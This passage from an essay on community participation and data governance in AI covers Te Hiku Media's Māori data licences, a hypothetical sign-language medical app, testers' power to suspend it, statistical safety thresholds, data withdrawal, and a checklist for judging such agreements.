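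Te Hiku Media has turned this idea into licences for its software. Under its licence for Rongo, an app that helps people pronounce Māori, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recording and the user's scores. It may use them to improve its speech models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only in ways that fit Māori values and help the language.

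Te Hiku Media forbids people to use Kaituhi, its transcription tool, to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise a company could transcribe thousands of hours of public broadcasts with Kaituhi and use the transcripts to train a competing product.

The third licence covers Papa Reo, a service that lets other developers add Māori speech recognition to their own software. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits data remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku Media may use it to improve the service. Kukutai reports that developers must sign a binding agreement before they get access. They must promise not to use the service for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. By contrast, Te Hiku Media wrote in 2022 that people who uploaded material to Google's services gave Google the right to create new works from it, which might include training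 its models.

These restrictions haven't kept Te Hiku Media from developing technology. It has produced Kaituhi and the first synthetic Māori voice, and is building Papa Reo under a seven-year national programme. But it started with advantages that few groups have, including public funding, thousands of hours of archived recordings and decades of trust.

The licences are also hard to enforce against outsiders. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Kukutai notes that the country's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. A contract binds only those who sign it, so it won't stop someone who copies Māori speech from a video site. Developers can use Papa Reo without receiving the archive behind it, which protects the archive better than a licence does.

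Te Hiku Media calls its licences a work in progress, so the terms could change after someone has shared a recording. Contributors should hear about any change and be able to withdraw if they dislike it.

Other groups have used labels instead of contracts. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, added labels to 1890 recordings in the Library of Congress to explain how others should treat the recordings. Labels help researchers who want to respect a community's wishes, but they don't restrain anyone else because they aren't legally enforceable.

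More Māori alternatives are appearing. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku Media's, and *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a network for storing data independently of government sites.

For the sign-language app, a Deaf association could hold the videos and let the company test its software on them without taking copies. The agreement should deal with the results separately. It might give the company 30 days to correct factual errors before the testers publish their findings, but no power to block publication. Groups can also use results for their own purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Māori tribes used neighbourhood vaccination figures to decide where to send their outreach teams. If testers need the company's permission to read or publish findings about their own group, the company controls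 the results, however the contract describes the arrangement.

### Who can stop the project

McCullough and Villeneuve ask whether people in the data will have the power to make an organisation stop using a system they think can't be made fair, and whether they will then have a fair alternative. A veto over the whole app would let 24 testers take it away from thousands of other Deaf people, some of whom may rely on it. But if the testers can only advise, the company can ignore a dangerous fault.

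A reasonable compromise is to let the testers suspend one function until the company repairs it or an independent expert overrules them. Hospitals would keep providing human interpreters in the meantime. The association would keep a full veto over new uses of the videos.

The agreement should set the standard in advance. For example, the app might translate medicine instructions only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 translations contain a dangerous mistake. To be 95% confident of that, the company needs about 3,000 randomly chosen instructions with no such mistake, because

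$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If the app's true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would get through 3,000 instructions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. If a Deaf tester can check one instruction a minute, checking all 3,000 takes 50 hours and costs $2,500 at $50 an hour.

A company that relaxes the standard after a bad result takes away the group's power to stop anything. British police chiefs did much the same when they lowered the match threshold for face searches after officers complained.

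### What changes as a result

There is little evidence that engaging with minority groups changes companies' products. *Participation in the age of foundation models*, a 2024 paper by Harini Suresh and colleagues, reviews attempts to involve the public in large general-purpose models, including by asking people to rate answers, write rules or red-team a model. In most of the projects, people could give advice but had no power to decide, and those who helped write rules often couldn't tell how their contributions had affected the model.

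One exercise did change how a product was trained. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A research model trained on the most widely supported rules showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own rules. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from this work about respecting disability rights to the rules it used to train Claude 3. The added principle doesn't necessarily mean that disabled people get better answers.

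Voting is also a poor way to find out what small groups need. A sample of 1,000 people would include about 10 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If all 10 supported a rule and 40% of everyone else did, the rule would get only 40.6% of the vote. Suresh and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the more controversial proposals, and these could easily include a rule that matters mainly to a minority.

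The more recent work doesn't fill this gap. The Queer in AI workshop didn't examine an actual product, and McCullough and Villeneuve give advice rather than study results. Te Hiku Media's software shows what a community can build for itself, but it isn't evidence that a company will change its plans when a group objects.

Companies could easily produce better evidence. Before the first session, the sign-language company could write down every change it already intends to make. Suppose the testers then make 40 recommendations and the company carries out 15. If 11 of those were already on its list, the engagement led to only four changes. The company should publish its list and the testers' recommendations, explain why it rejected the other 25, and test whether the four changes reduced mistakes. If its report thanks the testers but names no changes, readers have reason to suspect that the testers'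 advice changed nothing.

### How people leave

Removing someone's data from a trained model is much harder than letting them leave a meeting. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend explaining such limits on withdrawal before people agree to take part. The company can also make withdrawal more useful by keeping new videos out of training for 60 days. This gives people time to think again after the sessions, and deleting a video during that time removes it completely.

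Once a model has been trained on a tester's video, deleting the video won't change that model, so the agreement could set a date by which the company must replace it with one trained without the video. Retraining for every withdrawal might be too expensive, so the company could handle several together, perhaps twice a year. When testers leave, the company should also check whether those who remain still include every subgroup with reserved places.

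The association may also want to leave, in which case the company should lose access to the videos at once and retire any model trained on them within a fixed period. If the company abandons the app, it should give the association the test materials, so that Deaf people don't have to do the same work again for the next developer.

An outsider can check the right to leave by asking a volunteer to withdraw. If the volunteer loses pay, or has to give reasons or write three emails, participants have little freedom to leave in practice.

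### When no single group or use is in view

Unlike the sign-language app, a general-purpose model has no clear purpose or known users, so a panel like this one would have to imagine how people might use it. That is a bigger obstacle than cost. Such a panel for each of the 171 social groups in the stereotype test described at the start would cost about $5.9 million in total, which a leading AI company could afford.

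Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a model meant to work for almost everyone. A teacher can judge the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, for example, but would find it much harder to say whether respect or clarity matters more for every chatbot user. Companies also have little reason to share control, especially if the law doesn't make them responsible for what others do with their models.

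They propose using the middle layer described earlier, which they call the "subfloor" because it lies between the general model (the "foundation") and a particular product in a particular place (the "surface"). People would have more influence over the subfloor and the surface because they would know what they were discussing.

For example, a journalists' union could negotiate payment for articles used to train models, since a single writer has little bargaining power. In banking, people from groups at risk of discrimination could make test payments, and a hotline could collect reports of cards wrongly declined. For sign language, Deaf associations could maintain a shared test of medical signs, and Deaf patients at each hospital could decide whether to allow the app there.

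The layers make it harder to say who is responsible. If the app gets a dose wrong, the model's developer, the association that wrote the test and the hospital could blame one another. A contract should name which of them pays. The middle layer has to stay fairly narrow, because an organisation that tried to represent every English speaker would be almost as remote from them as the company that built the model.

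Suresh and colleagues offer their hypothetical examples as starting points for trials. Papa Reo is probably the closest to a working middle layer, although it was not set up to test the proposal. The tribes behind Te Hiku Media control it, other developers can build on it, and Harley reports that its methods are also meant to support languages such as Hawaiian and Samoan. Its progress is encouraging for language communities that have their own institutions, but it is weaker evidence for groups without them.

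General-purpose models also keep changing, but McCullough and Villeneuve's guidance is best suited to systems that stay the same after release. If the model behind the sign-language app changes four times a year, repeating the 50-hour check of medicine instructions each time would take 200 hours and cost $10,000 a year. The agreement should require the company to pay for each check and to keep using the old model until the new one has passed.

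### How an outsider can judge the agreement

A journalist, regulator or member of the group who wasn't involved can ask the company for evidence on seven points. Good answers on pay and privacy don't make up for a bad answer on what changed.

1. Who chose the participants, and which parts of the group were missing?
2. Which of the questions came from the group and not from the company?
3. Did everyone get paid for all their time, including those who left early?
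4. Who has confirmed that the company deleted the data on time, including every copy?
5. Can the group publish the results without the company's permission?
6. What result would have let the group stop the system or part of it, and did the company set that standard before the test?
7. What did the company change that it hadn't already planned to change, and did it help?
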